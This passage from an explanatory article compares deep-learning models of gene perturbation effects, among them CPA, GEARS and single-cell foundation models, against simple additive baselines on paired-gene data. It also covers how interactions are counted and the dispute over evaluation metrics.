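| Prediction for A and B together | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No change | y₀ | 1 |
| Average of the single profiles | (y_A + y_B)/2 | 2.5 |
| Addition | y_A + y_B − y₀ | 4 |

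The average contains only half of each effect, while addition includes both in full, so a model that outperforms the average may still do worse than addition. Addition subtracts the untreated level y₀ once because the sum would otherwise count it twice. Adding effects on a log scale means multiplying them on the original scale. If A doubles a gene's expression and B triples it, addition predicts a sixfold increase.

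Lotfollahi and colleagues tested CPA on Norman and colleagues' gene pairs by training 13 models, each without about ten of the 131 pairs in their version of the data. CPA's predictions matched the averages for the held-out pairs only about as well as a random sample of training cells did. Lotfollahi and colleagues concluded that the perturbations have similar effects on overall expression, with little non-linearity. CPA did predict the response to CBL and CNN1 together, but Norman and colleagues' coefficients suggest that adding the two genes' separate effects might have predicted much of it too. CPA became more accurate as training included more pairs, as the two-decoder example would suggest.

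### Seven networks against plain addition

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, ran the missing comparison. They used a processed version of the same data with 100 single-gene perturbations and 124 pairs. They trained on all the single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then tested on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

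They tested seven networks. Five were foundation models, which learn from gene expression in millions of cells before they are adapted to a task. Two of these, scGPT and scFoundation, were claimed to predict the effects of perturbations. The other three, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, had no such claim, so the researchers added a linear decoder to each. The last two networks were CPA and GEARS, which uses known relationships between genes.

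The error was the distance between the predicted and measured expression of the 1,000 genes most active in untreated cells:

error = √Σ(ŷ_g − y_g)²

Here ŷ_g and y_g are the predicted and measured log expression of gene g. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than addition, which used no data from pairs. The overall result was the same for other numbers of genes, for the genes that changed most, and when accuracy was measured by the correlation between predicted and measured changes.

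The networks may have performed poorly because they were not used well, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to prevent. They asked each model's developers to review the code used in the comparison. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the published figures use the original code. The researchers even gave UCE and scBERT the true expression of the switched-on genes as input. However, they mostly kept default settings and limited training to three days, whereas Lotfollahi and colleagues recommend a systematic search over settings for CPA. Some of CPA's deficit could therefore come from insufficient tuning.

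### Where the effects don't add

Addition can't predict interactions, so a network could improve on it most there. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared each measurement with the additive prediction and counted a difference as an interaction if it was too large to be noise. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 values (1,000 genes for each of 124 pairs), or about 4%.

In the example gene, addition predicts a rise of 3, from 1 to 4. If the measured value is 3, the interaction is buffering, because the rise is smaller than predicted. If it is 5, the interaction is synergistic. Buffering interactions made up 2.3% of all values and synergistic ones 0.6%. In the remaining interactions, the two perturbations had opposite effects on the gene when applied separately.

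The researchers then ranked each network's predictions by their distance from the additive prediction and counted how many of the top-ranked ones were real interactions. None of the networks did better than predicting no change. That baseline has some success because it differs most from the additive prediction for genes with large expected changes, which have the most room for buffering, but it can never predict synergy. The networks rarely predicted synergy either, and were usually wrong when they did.

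Many of the networks' apparent interactions seem to have arisen because their predictions barely changed in response to perturbations. For two haemoglobin genes that often ranked near the top, every network except Geneformer and scFoundation predicted almost no change, although the single perturbations had strong effects. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT didn't vary from one perturbation to another. Such constant predictions differ from the sum of the single effects wherever those effects are strong, even if the network has learned nothing about how they combine.

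This is a demanding test because Norman and colleagues picked the pairs from a map of interactions in cell growth. But it uses only one dataset from one cancer cell line, and the results may differ in other kinds of cell.

### The dispute over the metrics

Several groups have objected to how such benchmarks measure error. *PerturBench* (2024) objects that earlier benchmarks, including an early version of the Ahlmann-Eltze benchmark, used only squared error. The 2025 version of the Ahlmann-Eltze benchmark also reports correlations.

 

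A more serious objection is that squared error can favour a model that predicts no change over one that finds every real change. Suppose a perturbation raises only 10 of 1,000 genes, each by 2. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 10 × 2² = 40. A model that gets those ten genes exactly right but is off by 0.25 on each of the other 990 has a larger error, about 62. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that diluting the few real changes among many unchanged genes also harms training, because it drives networks towards the same average prediction for every perturbation. The paper gives more weight to the genes that matter biologically, and reports that training with this weighted error improves the models. It also calibrates each metric with a baseline that should score badly and one that should score well.

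Miller and colleagues argue similarly in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the networks' poor results are largely due to the metrics. They report that the networks outperform uninformative baselines when the metrics are well calibrated. This is a fair reply to benchmarks in which a network does worse than a single average prediction for all perturbations, but a weaker one to the test on pairs, because addition is an informative baseline that makes a different prediction for each pair. Addition also still outperformed the networks when Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored only the genes that changed most.

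If all perturbations stress the cells in a similar way, a model that always predicts the average response can correlate fairly well with the observed changes from untreated cells. *Systema* therefore evaluates predictions beyond the shift that perturbations share, and still finds simple baselines comparable to CPA, GEARS and scGPT. Its baseline for pairs is again the average of the two single profiles. This average predicts exactly half the change from untreated cells that adding the two effects would, so a correlation computed on those changes gives both predictions the same score.

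In their slides Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, accept that no metric is free of drawbacks:

| Measure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Easy to interpret | Sensitive to outliers |
| Correlation of expression levels | Easy to interpret | Usually very close to 1 |
| Correlation of changes from untreated cells | Easy to interpret | Shared effects favour the average prediction |
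| Correlation of differences from the average perturbation | Unaffected by shared effects | Harder to interpret, with no clear baseline |
| Share of non-additive genes found | Easy to interpret and relevant | Applies only to combinations |

They add that scoring only the most changed genes leaves out all the negative examples, so the score doesn't penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same.

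Much of the dispute is about a different task, predicting the effect of perturbing a gene that is not perturbed in the training data. Addition cannot help there because the gene's individual effect is unknown. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that no network consistently beat the average over training perturbations or a simple linear model. The best predictor was a linear model trained on perturbations in another dataset. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports a simple baseline that outperforms deep networks. For scGen's original task of transferring a response to an unseen group of cells, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a calibration method without a neural network matches or beats deep models, in a comparison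 that includes scGen and CPA.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 conference paper, argues against looking for a single overall winner. For each perturbation, it measures how much of the achievable improvement over untreated cells a simple baseline captures. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations, leaving others where a better model could help. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

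### Beating addition for the right reason

A latent model adds vectors by design, so if the measured effects happen to add, it can predict a pair well without having learned how the factors combine. It has to predict the pair better than the sum of the two single effects on measured expression. Even a lower overall error isn't conclusive, because that sum contains the measurement noise of both single experiments, and a network could smooth out the noise without learning anything about interactions.

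The genes that interact therefore provide the better evidence, but even there a model can beat addition without identifying which effects combine unusually. Buffering was almost four times as common as synergy, so shrinking every predicted sum might be enough. For the example gene with a measured value of 3, multiplying the summed change by 0.7 gives 3.1, while addition gives 4. A shrunken sum, with one factor for all pairs fitted on the training pairs, would be a useful extra baseline, because a network that beats it must have captured something about which effects combine unusually.

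Choosing the interacting genes can also bias the test. If researchers select genes whose measurements disagree with addition, some of that disagreement is noise, so addition will look worse on those genes than it is. They can avoid this by dividing each condition's cells into two halves, using one half to choose the genes and the other to make and score the predictions.
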